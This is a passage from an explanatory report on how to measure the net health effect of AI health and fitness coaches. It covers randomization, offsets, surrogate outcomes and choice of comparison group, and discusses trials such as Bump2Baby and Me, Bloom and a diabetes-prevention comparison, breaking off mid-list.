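# Measuring the Net Effect of AI Coaches on Health and Lifestyle Behavior

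## What AI health coaches do and what a net outcome is

An AI coach is AI software that advises or prompts a person about health or lifestyle, such as how far to walk, when to go to bed, or whether to take a rest day for a sore knee. Some AI coaches are dedicated apps that work with a watch or fitness tracker, and others are general chatbots that people use for the same purpose. The net effect of a coach is the difference in people's overall outcomes, including all side effects, between being offered the coach and not being offered it.

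That difference is hard to measure, partly because a coach mostly records the behavior it prompts. An app can log an extra evening walk, but not the gym class its user would otherwise have gone to.

### The products in late 2026

Google sells the most prominent dedicated coach. *Google Health Coach is becoming globally available* (Google, 2026) describes a service that runs on Google's Gemini models and comes with a subscription at $9.99 a month or $99 a year. It left preview on May 19, 2026, first for owners of eligible Fitbit and Pixel Watch devices. New users begin with a conversation about their goals, routine, equipment and injuries. The coach then helps them set weekly targets and suggests a daily focus based on their progress, their readiness and the weather. It draws on exercise and sleep data, food and menstrual-cycle logs, location and, in the United States, medical records. It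 sends unprompted nudges and answers questions at any hour. The same software therefore helps set the target, prompts the user toward it and tracks progress. *A new era for your wellness* (Helgren, 2026), Google's announcement of the app that includes the coach, warns in its footnotes that the AI's answers may be inaccurate or incomplete and the coach is not for medical purposes.

OpenAI instead added health data to a general chatbot. Its Health feature lets ChatGPT read a user's medical records and Apple Health, which stores data from phones, wearables and fitness apps. According to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the feature is open to eligible US users on free and paid plans, on the web and iOS. People can ask how their sleep relates to their workouts, or how a new lab result compares with the last one. ChatGPT can also send an update on its own when it detects a new trend in the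 Apple Health data. Since September 28, users have been able to select a chart or record and get a personal explanation without typing a question, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). OpenAI does not offer the feature for diagnosis or treatment, but it does offer coaching in the ordinary sense. In a sample chat pictured in OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT suggests that a user who has skipped a workout go for a brisk 25-minute walk once dinner is over, taking into account how active they have been lately.

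In July 2026 OpenAI said that more than 300 million people a week bring health-related questions to ChatGPT, up from the 230 million it reported in January in *Introducing ChatGPT Health*. These are the company's own counts and they cover every kind of health question, so the number of people who get something like coaching must be smaller. Google's launch announcement gives no user count. An independent Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 U.S. adults in June 2026 found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, such as working out what is causing a symptom (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*).

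Some of the people this advice affects never open the app. OpenAI estimated that in October US users sent more than 40 million messages a week about someone else's healthcare, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026). Measuring only users' own health would miss any effects on these other people, such as parents, children and spouses.

Both companies test their products before release, but the tests they describe mainly assess the advice. OpenAI works with hundreds of physicians to write realistic health scenarios and rubrics for grading answers, then scores its models against them. Google evaluates its coach for safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalization. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47% of chatbot health users rate the information extremely or very helpful and only 5% rate it unhelpful. Even when the advice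 is sound and users like it, several more things have to happen before it can improve anyone's health.

### From advice to action to health

For the suggested 25-minute walk to do any good, someone has to receive the suggestion, it has to suit them, they have to take the walk, and the walk has to improve their health. An estimate of the benefit can go wrong at any of these steps.

People choose whether to use an AI coach, so comparing users with non-users leads to selection bias, which is error that arises because the two groups differ in ways that affect the outcome. In the Pew survey, 44% of college graduates used chatbots for health, against 23% of people with a high-school education or less. The figures were 48% for upper-income adults and 28% for lower-income ones, and 44% for adults under 30 and 17% for those 65 and over. The gap was even wider by attitude, with 60% of people who were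 more excited than concerned about AI using chatbots for health, against 21% of those who were more concerned. Younger, richer and better-educated people tend to be healthier anyway. If coach users turn out fitter than non-users, some of that difference existed before they used a coach, as economists found with a workplace wellness program in Illinois.

The advice itself can also do direct harm. For example, a coach might recommend a brisk walk to someone without knowing that they have a stress fracture. *‘The coach suggested I ditch my dog’* (Blake, 2026) reports complaints from users about highly questionable fitness advice from Google's coach. Persistent reminders can be a problem too. In *I've used Google Health for 2 months. Here's what I love*, Bhatia (2026) describes asking the coach once whether it was fine to take two supplements together before bed. The coach then asked almost every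 evening whether Bhatia was keeping to the "routine". A less skeptical user could end up with a supplement habit that no one had recommended.

Even when the advice is sound and the user takes the suggested walk, the walk may replace something else. Substitution is the use of the coach in place of an alternative, such as a clinician, a friend or another form of exercise. If the user would otherwise have played half an hour of badminton, the app logs a gain where there was probably a small loss. Substitution matters more when it affects medical care. In the Pew survey, 15% of adults said they use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor, which could lead them to skip a visit they need or to make a timely one they would otherwise have missed. HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026) reports on a West Health-Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults. Among those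 who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 27% said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% said they could not. The loss probably differs between these groups, because people who could have paid may have given up an appointment that people unable to pay might not have had anyway.

Compensation is a change in another behavior, or in the body's energy use, that cancels part of the gain from a healthy activity such as a walk. The walker may eat a larger dessert or spend the next morning on the sofa. In risk compensation, people take more risk because they believe they are better protected. For example, a user whose app shows an excellent week may decide that a blood-pressure check can wait.

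The remaining effect on the person's health may be small. In one randomized trial, people followed AI advice without lasting benefit, so a high compliance rate is not enough to show that a coach improves health either.

Direct harm, substitution, compensation and risk compensation are real consequences of offering the coach, so an evaluator should keep them in the result. Selection bias is an error in the comparison, not an effect on the user, and should be removed.

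### Counterfactuals and randomization

Bhatia also asked Google's coach to compare a month of sleep on days with and without a workout. Sleep was very slightly better on the days without one. We can't tell from this whether exercise hurts Bhatia's sleep, because the workouts may have fallen on busy weekdays, when Bhatia might sleep worse with or without a workout. To isolate the effect of a workout, we would need to compare sleep on the same Tuesday with and without it, but we can observe only one of the two.

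The counterfactual for an AI coach is what would have happened to the same people without the coach. Statisticians write $Y_i(1)$ for the outcome person $i$ would have if offered the coach and $Y_i(0)$ for the outcome without the offer. The effect on that person is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$. Nobody can observe this effect, because only one of the two outcomes occurs for each person.

Two common shortcuts can misstate a coach's effect. Comparing users before and after they start can mislead because people often take up a coach at a turning point, such as in January or after a bad checkup, and many of them would have changed something anyway. The other shortcut is to compare users with non-users, who may already differ in how active they are. Suppose users walk 8,000 steps a day and would have walked 7,600 without the coach, while non-users walk 6,500. The comparison shows a gain of 1,500 steps, but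 the coach caused only 400 of them, and the other 1,100 come from selection bias.

Randomization avoids this problem by estimating an average effect instead of each person's effect. The evaluator decides at random who in a pool of people gets the offer. Because this choice doesn't depend on income, motivation or bad knees, the two groups are alike on average in all of these, and also in traits that nobody measured. The group without the offer can therefore serve as the counterfactual for the group with it, and the difference between their average outcomes estimates the average of $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$.

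Two small groups that are alike on average can still differ by chance. If daily steps vary between people with a standard deviation of 3,000, the difference between two groups of 100 has a standard error of about 420 steps, so a true effect of 400 would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error falls to about 130, and the same effect is much easier to detect.

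The coin flip has to decide who is offered a coach, because an evaluator cannot make anyone use one. *Don't like Google Health's AI Coach?* (Persaud, 2026) explains how to switch off Google's coach. The evaluator still counts people who switch it off in the group that was offered it. Dropping them would bring back selection bias, because only people who liked the coach enough to keep it would remain.

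Researchers also need to define carefully what a trial offers participants. When OpenAI tested a separate health space inside ChatGPT, more than 70% of health conversations among people with access took place outside it. A trial that withheld only the Health feature would therefore test whether adding health records to ChatGPT improves health, a much narrower question than whether AI advice does.

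### The net effect and the offset rate

Coaches change more than one thing, so the evaluator needs a way to add the changes up. For outcomes numbered $k = 1, 2, \dots, K$, with a weight $w_k$ for each, the net effect is

$$N = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \left( \bar{Y}_k^{\text{offered}} - \bar{Y}_k^{\text{not offered}} \right)$$

To calculate $N$, we take each outcome's average among people offered the coach, subtract its average among people not offered it, and multiply the difference by a weight for how much one unit of that outcome matters. We then add the results. Harms have negative weights. A trial's averages give an estimate of $N$, whose true value refers to the whole population. Here is an invented example, with weights in days of good health per person over a year.

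| Outcome, per person | Offered | Not offered | Difference | Weight (days) | Contribution (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of activity a week | 180 | 150 | +30 | +0.05 | +1.5 |
| Injuries in the year | 0.12 | 0.10 | +0.02 | −20 | −0.4 |
| Delayed diagnoses in the year | 0.003 | 0.002 | +0.001 | −300 | −0.3 |
| Net effect | | | | | +0.8 |

The coach's net effect is a gain of 0.8 days of good health per person. Most of the judgment in this calculation is in choosing the weights. If a delayed diagnosis were counted as a loss of 1,100 days of good health, about three years, the net effect would be zero. An evaluator should therefore state the weights before seeing the results, so that readers who disagree can substitute their own. The outcomes also must not overlap. If the weight on activity already allows for the injuries that activity causes, including a separate row for injuries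 means counting them twice.

The offset rate is the share of an expected gain that is cancelled:

$$\text{offset rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{observed gain}}{\text{expected gain}}$$

Suppose the coach prompts an evening walk, and the app logs an average of 25 minutes of prompted walking a day per person offered it. In a randomized comparison, total daily movement rises by only 15 minutes. The offset rate is 1 − 15/25, or 40%. The rate is zero if none of the logged gain is cancelled, 100% if all of it is, and above 100% if people end up moving less than they would have without the coach. It is negative if the walks lead people to move more at other times too.

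The expected gain here is based on the walking people actually did. If the evaluator had assumed that everyone walks every evening, the rate would combine two different problems, people ignoring the prompt and people walking but then sitting down.

A total outcome, such as all movement in a day, covers everything that matters, not only the part the coach prompts or records. A randomized comparison on a total outcome already includes every offset. The 15 minutes are what remains after the skipped badminton and the lazy morning, even if no one knows they happened. An evaluator who subtracts another 40% after reading that people compensate for exercise gets 9 minutes and counts the same offset twice.

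A total counts only the offsets within the behavior and period it measures. If someone exercises and then moves less for the rest of the day, their total movement for that day reflects both, but it doesn't show whether they also ate more. Similarly, a twelve-week trial misses an injury in week twenty.

Even when a good trial's result already includes the offsets, estimating them separately helps explain a disappointing result and apply the findings to other people. A finding of no change in total movement is equally consistent with everyone ignoring the coach and with everyone following its advice but then moving less at other times. Better prompts are needed in the first case but would not help in the second. Offsets may also differ between people. An evening walk may be nearly all gain for an office worker who would otherwise have been sitting, but may mostly replace other movement for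 a letter carrier who has been walking since six in the morning. The office worker's 15 minutes are a poor guide to the letter carrier's result unless the evaluator knows how much of the gain was cancelled, and by what.

The last reason is that the outcome people care about most is often too slow or too rare to observe. Heart attacks take years to develop, so almost none will occur in a three-month trial of a few hundred people, with or without a coach. The evaluator then has to estimate how much the coach changes movement, how much of that change is offset by extra eating and rest, and how the remaining change affects the heart over decades. If the evaluator leaves out an offset, the estimate will be wrong, and there will be no direct measurement of the outcome to reveal the error.

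## Choosing outcomes that can show whether health improved

Evaluators who cannot wait years to count heart attacks have to use surrogate outcomes. These are early or easy measures, such as steps or weight, used in place of the health result people care about. Most of the evidence on AI coaches is based on surrogates, some of which are much more closely related to health than others.

### Seven outcomes, from app use to health

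When an AI coach suggests an evening walk, an evaluator could measure any of the outcomes below. The list starts with the outcomes that are easiest to measure and least informative about health.

| Outcome | Example | What it can hide | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Opens the app five days a week | Whether the user did anything else | Almost nothing, since the company has the logs |
| Stated intention | "I'll walk tonight" | Whether the user went | One survey question |
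| Self-reported behavior | "I walked four times last week" | Poor memory and the wish to give a good answer | A short survey |
| Measured target behavior | Evening walks on a tracker | The badminton that the walk replaced | A tracker for each person |
| Total behavior | All movement in the day | Extra eating, injuries | A tracker that both groups wear all day for weeks |
| Clinical markers | Blood pressure, blood sugar | Whether the change will prevent any illness | A clinic visit or lab test for each person |
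| Illness, function and well-being | Diabetes, climbing stairs, mood | Harms too rare or slow to appear in the trial | Often thousands of people or years of follow-up |

Unlike the other outcomes in the last row, well-being is inexpensive to measure, because a questionnaire is enough. It belongs in that row because people care about how they feel, too. But well-being is self-reported, so measuring it has some of the same weaknesses as asking people how much they walked.

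Illness is expensive to study mainly because a trial needs so many people. Suppose a share $p_0$ of people get an illness without the coach and a share $p_1$ get it with the coach. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_0 - p_1)^2}$$

people. If the coach cuts a common condition from 20% to 14%, about 610 people per group are enough. If it cuts heart attacks from 1% to 0.8%, the trial needs about 35,000 per group.

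Engagement data, which companies collect automatically, is a poor guide to benefit. EMJ's *App Helps Reduce Gestational Weight Gain* describes a 2026 randomized trial of an app for pregnant women. The app reduced weight gain on average, although fewer than 20% of participants stayed highly engaged with it. A company that judged the app by its retention figures might have dropped it even though it worked.

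### What evaluators of AI coaches usually measure

*Evaluation Strategies for Large Language Model-Based Models in Exercise and Health Coaching* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 evaluations of coaches built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Sixteen used human ratings, typically expert scores or user surveys. Eight used automated measures, such as how accurately a model classified movements in a video. None measured long-term outcomes such as sustained behavior change or physical improvement.

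Lai and colleagues also scored each evaluation for rigor. They gave one point each for a real or simulated user setting, real user data, validated questionnaires, a report of how well raters agreed, and a comparison with a baseline such as a human expert. The median score was 2.5 out of 5. A study can score 5 without measuring whether anyone's health or behavior changed.

Two studies got full marks. One tested GPTCoach with 16 users and mainly found that 93% of the coaching fitted motivational interviewing, a counseling style, and that personalization scored 4.6. The other gave 273 people written descriptions of a week of their own step counts, then asked how engaging the descriptions were and how much they helped people reflect. These are sensible things to check while designing a coach, but neither result measures whether people walked more.

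Even the word "effectiveness" may refer to a rating. For one heart-health coach in the review, the effectiveness scores of 4.4 for its messages and 2.8 for the alternative were experts' opinions of how well the messages would work.

The review left out commercial products such as WHOOP Coach because their makers had not published enough technical detail. Those companies may have better evidence.

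### People who followed the advice and felt no better

One large trial did measure what happened after people received advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a broadly representative sample of 2,302 UK adults for *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Most of the team worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Participants chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions about it. They then talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in May 2024.

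The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions. Eight covered every combination of three choices: whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific actions or general advice, and whether the model could see the participant's personal details. In the ninth, participants talked to the chatbot about a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later to report what they had done and how they felt.

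In the eight advice conditions, 75.6% of people said they had followed the advice. The chatbot also made suggestions to people who talked about hobbies, and 59.5% of them said they had followed those. Talking about a personal problem therefore added only about 16 percentage points. Letting the model see personal details raised the share who said they had followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People did not follow high-stakes advice noticeably less often than trivial advice.

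The researchers combined ten questionnaires, on subjects including mood, anxiety, sleep and physical symptoms, into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had received personal advice scored 0.09 points lower than the hobby group (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). At the follow-up, within three weeks, they scored 0.02 points lower (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04), so there was no clear difference. An evaluation that measured well-being only on the first day would have reported a harm that was no longer clear at the follow-up. The share of people whose depression or anxiety symptoms got meaningfully worse was similar across conditions, at roughly 6–8%.

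An evaluator who looked only at the advice group could have made the opposite mistake and credited the advice with a benefit. By the follow-up, people in that group who said they had followed the advice had improved by 0.11 points more than those who said they had not, but the same gap in the hobby group was 0.17 points. Luettgau and colleagues point out that motivated people may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Some participants may also have reported both because they thought the researchers hoped to hear it. Or perhaps following through on any small plan does people good, in which case advice about a hobby helped about as much as advice about a personal problem.

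The trial cannot settle this, partly because it used an active control, meaning that the comparison group also talked to a chatbot instead of getting nothing. Well-being in both groups ended up roughly where it began, which suggests that neither conversation had a lasting benefit, but without a group that had no chatbot, the trial cannot show how well-being would have changed anyway.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the result. The trial tested one short conversation with a model that is now more than two years old, while Google's coach can prompt someone every day for months using data from their watch. A second AI model screened the replies and blocked potentially harmful ones, which about 1% of participants would otherwise have seen. Nobody checked whether participants had done what they reported. Three weeks is also too short for many physical benefits to appear, and the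 trial included no physical measurements. Someone who started walking after the conversation might have had lower blood pressure by October even if they were no happier in July.

### Less diabetes at the same weight

In the Bump2Baby and Me trial, weight was a surrogate outcome that understated how useful the coaching was. Coaching made no difference to weight, but fewer of the coached women developed gestational diabetes, which is high blood sugar that begins in pregnancy.

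*Bump2Baby and Me* (O'Reilly, Burden and colleagues, 2021) sets out the plan for a trial of health coaching through a phone app. Women at high risk of gestational diabetes, at hospitals in Ireland, the UK, Spain and Australia, would receive either usual care or usual care plus the coaching. The coaches were people with backgrounds in fields such as nursing and nutrition, so the trial's results are not evidence that AI coaching works. The coaches would hold two live video sessions with each woman, one at enrollment and one after the birth. Between sessions they would send text and video messages, and the app would send automated reminders about each woman's goals. Coaching would continue until a year after the birth.

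The trial's primary outcome, the main result it was designed to test, was body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height) a year after the birth. The researchers expected coaching to lower it by 0.8 points. Instead, both groups returned to their pre-pregnancy weight, according to CORDIS's *Lifestyle change app boosts maternal health outcomes*, an EU summary of the project.

The trial's results appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. *Bump2Baby & Me+ (B2B&Me+)*, the plan for a successor study (O'Reilly, McDonnell and colleagues, 2026), reports that 14.0% of the coached women developed gestational diabetes, compared with 20.0% of the others (P = 0.027). That is about one fewer case for every 17 women offered coaching. A year after the birth, the coached women's weight was no better than the others', but they had lower fasting blood sugar (5.01 compared with 5.17 mmol/L), lower insulin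 and triglycerides, and slightly higher HDL, the "good" cholesterol.

Changes in what the women ate or how much they moved could explain this, since both can affect blood sugar without much change in weight. Alternatively, the trial itself may have helped the comparison group. Sharleen O'Reilly, who led the project, told CORDIS that having scales at home and knowing their risk may have helped both groups return to their earlier weight. If so, comparing the groups could not show that effect, because both had scales and knew their risk.

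The diabetes result is encouraging, but less secure than its P value suggests. Gestational diabetes was a secondary outcome, and the plan listed 12 areas of secondary outcomes. With 12 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 46%. The better blood results make chance a less likely explanation, but insulin, blood sugar and blood fats tend to move together, so they are not separate confirmations. Other trials offer some support. King's College London's *Research shows lifestyle interventions in pregnancy reduce gestational diabetes risk* describes a pooled analysis of data from many women that found some benefit overall, although one of the trials, UPBEAT, found no reduction. The successor study cannot settle the question on its own, because it compares women who attend the hospitals in different months instead of randomizing who gets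 coaching.

Gestational diabetes is also partly a surrogate outcome. Women who have had it are about ten times as likely to develop type 2 diabetes later, but preventing gestational diabetes might not prevent the later disease. Eades (2026) reviewed technology-based programs meant to prevent type 2 diabetes after gestational diabetes and found only very low-certainty evidence that they help.

### When a surrogate can be trusted

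The two trials went wrong at different points in the same simple equation. Write $\Delta_S$ for the coach's effect on the surrogate and $\Delta_Y$ for its effect on the health outcome. Then

$$\Delta_Y = b\,\Delta_S + d$$

where $b$ is how much health changes for each unit of change the coach causes in the surrogate, and $d$ is whatever the coach does to health by other routes. For GPT-4o's advice, $\Delta_S$ was 16 percentage points of extra advice-following, but well-being did not improve, so either $b$ was close to zero or something in $d$ cancelled the gain. In Bump2Baby and Me, $\Delta_S$ was about zero for weight, and the benefit seems to have come through $d$.

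A surrogate is therefore a good substitute only if $b$ is well known and $d$ is small. Comparing people within a trial can give a badly wrong estimate of $b$. In Bump2Baby and Me, women who weighed themselves during both pregnancy and the following year reduced their BMI by 3.45 points more than women who didn't, which is more than four times the difference the trial was designed to detect. Yet both randomized groups returned to their earlier weight. Women who keep weighing themselves probably differ in other ways from women who don't. Earlier randomized trials that measured both the surrogate and the health outcome, ideally with similar coaching, give a better estimate of $b$.

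### Why self-reports drift toward what the coach praises

If everyone in a trial exaggerates their exercise equally, the exaggeration cancels out when we compare the groups. The trouble is that a coach can change how people report:

$$\text{reported difference} = \text{true difference} + (\text{error}_{\text{coached}} - \text{error}_{\text{not coached}})$$

Suppose a coach adds 10 minutes of walking a week. If both groups overstate their walking by 30 minutes, a survey still gives the correct difference of 10 minutes. If the coached group overstates it by 45 minutes and the other group by 30, the survey gives a difference of 25 minutes. Recruiting more people would make that estimate more precise but would not remove the 15-minute error.

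A coach could cause this in several ways. Users learn which answer is the good one from praise and from repeated questions, like the ones Google's coach asked Bhatia about supplements. Reminders make walks easier to remember, while someone without a coach may forget a walk to the shops. A coach that congratulates people for taking the stairs may also change what they count as exercise.

In some trials, participants' own reports have improved more clearly than their measured outcomes. NIHR ARC East Midlands' *Promoting physical activity in women with a history of gestational diabetes* describes a trial of a lifestyle program that included an app. Women in the program walked about 500 more steps a day, which was not a statistically significant difference, but they reported more confidence about exercise, less anxiety and a better quality of life. They may really have felt better, which would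 be a benefit, but it would not show that they had moved more. Similarly, employees offered a wellness program at the US retailer BJ's reported healthier habits without matching gains in their clinical measurements.

Participants will nearly always know whether they have a coach, but the people measuring them don't have to. In Bump2Baby and Me, the plan was to blind the researchers who collected the data and the clinicians who treated the women, so that they would not know who was in which group. Blinding stops a researcher who hopes the coach works from rounding a weight down or asking a leading question, but it does not stop a participant from exaggerating on a questionnaire.

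Passive measurement, in which a device records behavior without asking the person anything, deals with that problem, but both groups need the same device. The Bump2Baby plan included tracking activity by phone for the coached women only, so the phone data cannot show whether they moved more than the other women. The researchers had to use a questionnaire to compare the groups.

A coach's praise can also bias passively collected data. If a coach persuades someone to carry their phone to the kitchen, the phone records more steps even if the person walks no farther. A wristband worn day and night avoids most of this bias, and the evaluator can check that both groups wore it for the same number of hours. It is also best to hide the step count during the trial, because seeing it could change the comparison group's behavior, as the scales may have done.

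### Setting the outcomes before the trial

For a new coach, an evaluator could choose the outcomes in this order:

1. Choose one primary outcome, and make it a total. It should be as close to health as the trial's length and budget allow. For the evening-walk coach, a reasonable choice is all daily movement, recorded by a wristband in both groups. If the users have high blood pressure and the trial can run for a year, blood pressure is better.

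2. List the few offsets most likely to cancel the gain. Movement later in the day is already in the total, so the list for the walking coach might be extra eating, injuries and missed medical appointments. Keep it short, because every extra comparison is another chance of a false alarm. With four independent tests the chance of at least one is 19%, against 46% with twelve.

3. Follow people for long enough that the slowest offset on the list could appear. Extra rest may show up the same day, but a knee injury from a new walking habit could take months. If a missed appointment might delay a diagnosis by a year, a six-month trial can count the missed appointment but not its full effect on health.

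4. Register all of this publicly before the first participant joins, including the date of the final measurement, how large a difference would matter and how the analysis will treat missing data. Otherwise a researcher with a dozen results can decide afterwards which one was the main one.

A trial of GDm-Health, an app for managing gestational diabetes, illustrates why the last step matters. The app did not improve the primary outcome, average blood sugar, according to Fierce Biotech's *Drayson remote monitoring app misses endpoint in gestational diabetes trial*. But NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre's *Gestational diabetes app study show positive results* (2018) announced the trial as a success.

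## Choosing what the coach is compared with

A trial measures the difference between two groups, so its result depends on what the comparison group gets as well as on the coach. In this invented example, people offered the coach always end up walking 6,800 steps a day, and only what the comparison group gets varies.

| What the comparison group gets | Its daily steps | Coach's apparent effect | Question |
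|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6,000 | +800 | Is the coach better than no help? |
| A place on a waiting list | 5,900 | +900 | Is it better to start now than later? |
| Usual care | 6,100 | +700 | Does the coach add to what a clinic already does? |
| The same app without AI | 6,700 | +100 | Does the AI add to goals, reminders and tracking? |
| The chatbot people already use | 6,600 | +200 | Is a dedicated coach better than a general one? |
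| A human coach | 6,900 | −100 | Can the coach replace a person? |

All six results are correct, but they are useful for different decisions. A company deciding whether to add a language model to its fitness app needs the +100. A clinic with no coaching to offer needs the +700. To estimate the net effect, an evaluator should usually leave the comparison group alone, because without the coach some people would do nothing, some would use a step counter and some would ask ChatGPT. That mixture is the counterfactual. (Taking AI away from existing users is a different comparison again, since losing a coach may not be the reverse of gaining one.)

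### Groups that get little or nothing

Some studies have no comparison group. In *The Effect of an AI-Based, Autonomous, Digital Health Intervention* (Leitner et al., 2024), adults with high blood pressure received AI lifestyle coaching. *AI-Based Health Coaching Aids Blood Pressure Management* (Solomon, 2024) reports that their systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, fell by 5.6 mmHg in 12 weeks. Some of that fall might have happened without the coaching, because people tend to join such studies when their readings are unusually high, and such readings tend to be followed by lower ones.

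*Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* reports that in a trial of Alive-PD, an automated program for people at risk of diabetes, HbA1c fell by 0.26 percentage points with the program and by 0.18 points with usual care. HbA1c measures average blood sugar over the past few months. The program therefore caused a fall of only about 0.08 points, and more than two-thirds of the improvement would have happened without it. The program did better on fasting blood sugar, which fell by 7.4 mg/dL, compared with 2.2 mg/dL with usual care.

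"Usual care" can mean different things. In a Japanese trial of a blood-pressure app for people with kidney disease, *Effects of a Hypertension Management Mobile App on Urinary Sodium Excretion*, the comparison group got lifestyle counseling at clinic visits every one to three months. Many people with high blood pressure get much less than that, so an app might do more for them. An evaluator should therefore report what care the comparison group received.

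Putting the comparison group on a waiting list makes recruitment easier, because everyone eventually gets the coach. But someone who expects a coach in March may put off exercising until then, which makes the coach look better than it is. The comparison also ends once the waiting group gets the coach, so it cannot show whether the benefit lasts.

### What the AI adds to an app

Most AI coaches come with goals, charts and reminders, which might help without any AI. Measuring what the AI adds requires comparing the full coach with a version that lacks only the AI. Trials that come close to this comparison have so far found little or no clear extra benefit from the AI.

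*Artificial intelligence applications in exercise and physical activity for public health* describes a 2020 trial by Persell and colleagues in 333 adults with uncontrolled high blood pressure. One group got an app with a conversational AI coach, and the other got an app that only tracked their readings. Both groups measured their blood pressure at home. After six months, systolic pressure was 2.0 mmHg lower in the AI group (95% interval −4.9 to 0.8), so the AI may have lowered blood pressure by a useful amount or not at all. The AI group also reported 27 more minutes of exercise a week, but that interval included zero too (−5 to 59). The only clear gain was in the AI group's confidence that they could control their blood pressure.

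In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested a newer kind of coach, a chatbot called Beebo that runs on GPT-4o inside the Bloom iPhone exercise app. For four weeks, 26 people used the full app and 28 used a version without the language model, in which they chose activities from a menu and got standard reminders on the same schedule. Both versions showed a garden on the phone's lock screen that grew as people completed their plans.

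The share of people getting the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week rose from 31% to 74% with the AI and from 41% to 71% without it. Wearable data on steps, distance, calories and exercise time showed no statistically significant difference between the groups, although people with the AI spent 5.6 times as long in the app.

The number of active people doubled, but the study had no group without the app, so nobody can say how much activity would have risen anyway. Some of the increase may have had other causes. Everyone had volunteered, and the researchers paid them between $126 and $250. The study also ran in May and June, while its baseline covered the three months before, when the weather was presumably worse for walking.

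On a five-point scale, people's belief that their activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points with Beebo, the AI coach, and by 0.8 without it. Enjoyment of exercise rose by 0.33 points with Beebo and 0.22 without. Jörke and colleagues did not run significance tests on the surveys, but a rough calculation from their published averages and standard deviations gives a 95% interval of about 0 to 0.9 points for the difference in beliefs and about −0.15 to 0.37 for the difference in enjoyment. The difference in enjoyment could easily be chance. The difference in beliefs is more promising, but it is one of dozens of survey results, and a simpler chatbot without a language model might have had the same effect.

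How large an effect on activity could so small a trial have missed? In a simple comparison of two groups this size, the 95% interval extends on each side of the estimate by about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{26}+\frac{1}{28}} \approx 0.53$$

standard deviations. Suppose people's changes in daily steps have a standard deviation of 2,500. Then even if both groups had improved by exactly the same amount, the AI could still be adding 1,300 steps a day or taking 1,300 away. Daily tracker data may narrow this a little. Jörke and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect only a difference of 0.78 standard deviations or more. Health apps more often produce effects of around 0.3, which would take at least 352 people to detect. Bloom's results therefore count against a very large short-term benefit from the AI, but not against an ordinary one.

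The ordinary features may well produce most of the effect. People in both groups most often credited the plans, the reminders and the garden for keeping them active. *Digital Educational Strategies to Implement Evidence-Based Care for Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* cites a pooled analysis of 28 trials in which apps and fitness trackers added about 1,850 steps a day. A coach that includes those features could look very effective compared with no intervention, even if its AI contributed little.

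### AI and human exercise partners

Four weeks may be too short for a change in beliefs to become a habit. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (Silacci, Cherubini and colleagues, 2026) randomized 280 students at the University of Lausanne to four groups and followed them for six months. All four groups got the same app and a goal of 10,000 steps a day. One group walked alone, and another had fellow participants as partners. The other two had Alex, an AI partner that also ran on GPT-4o, drawn as a human for one group and as a cyborg for the other. Alex chatted and sent encouragement, and the app showed invented progress for Alex that students could compare with their own. After three months, the researchers removed the partners and tracked the students for another three.

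No group with a partner walked significantly more than the students without one. But students with human partners walked more than those with the cyborg, both while they had partners and afterwards.

Walking fell in every group from baseline to the months with partners, which included winter holidays and exams, but it fell slightly more in the AI groups. On the scale of the researchers' model, it fell by 0.11 units among students who were alone and by 0.21 in both AI groups. Silacci and colleagues list their prediction that partners would increase walking as partly supported because the AI groups' changes differed significantly from those of the students alone, but the difference was in the opposite direction from their prediction.

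This is still weak evidence that AI partners discourage walking. Only 128 of the 280 students provided step data for the full six months, and they may not be typical. By the researchers' calculation, the trial had only a 62% chance of detecting even a medium-to-large effect.

Students did feel a stronger bond with Alex, rating it about 4.0 to 4.5 out of 7, compared with 2.5 to 2.7 for human partners. But the human partners were strangers assigned by the researchers, and some pairs never exchanged a message, whereas Alex wrote at 1 p.m. whenever a day had passed without contact. A friend who already liked walking or a trained coach might have been much harder to beat.

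### Matching a human coach

The largest test of an AI coach against trained human coaches used the Diabetes Prevention Program, a year-long American course on diet, exercise and weight for people with prediabetes (blood sugar above normal but below the diabetic range). In *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 368 adults who had prediabetes and were overweight or obese. They referred half to an automated version of the program and half to a remote one led by human coaches.

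The automated version was a phone app with a digital scale. It used reinforcement learning, which learns from the results of earlier actions, to personalize its notifications about food, exercise and weight. Unlike Beebo or ChatGPT, it did not hold conversations. The human coaches held 16 weekly sessions and then met participants less often for the rest of the year.

To count as a success, a participant had to keep HbA1c below 6.5%, the threshold for diabetes, and meet at least one of three targets by 12 months:

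- lose at least 5% of their weight
- lose at least 4% and be active for at least 150 minutes a week
- lower their HbA1c by at least 0.2 percentage points

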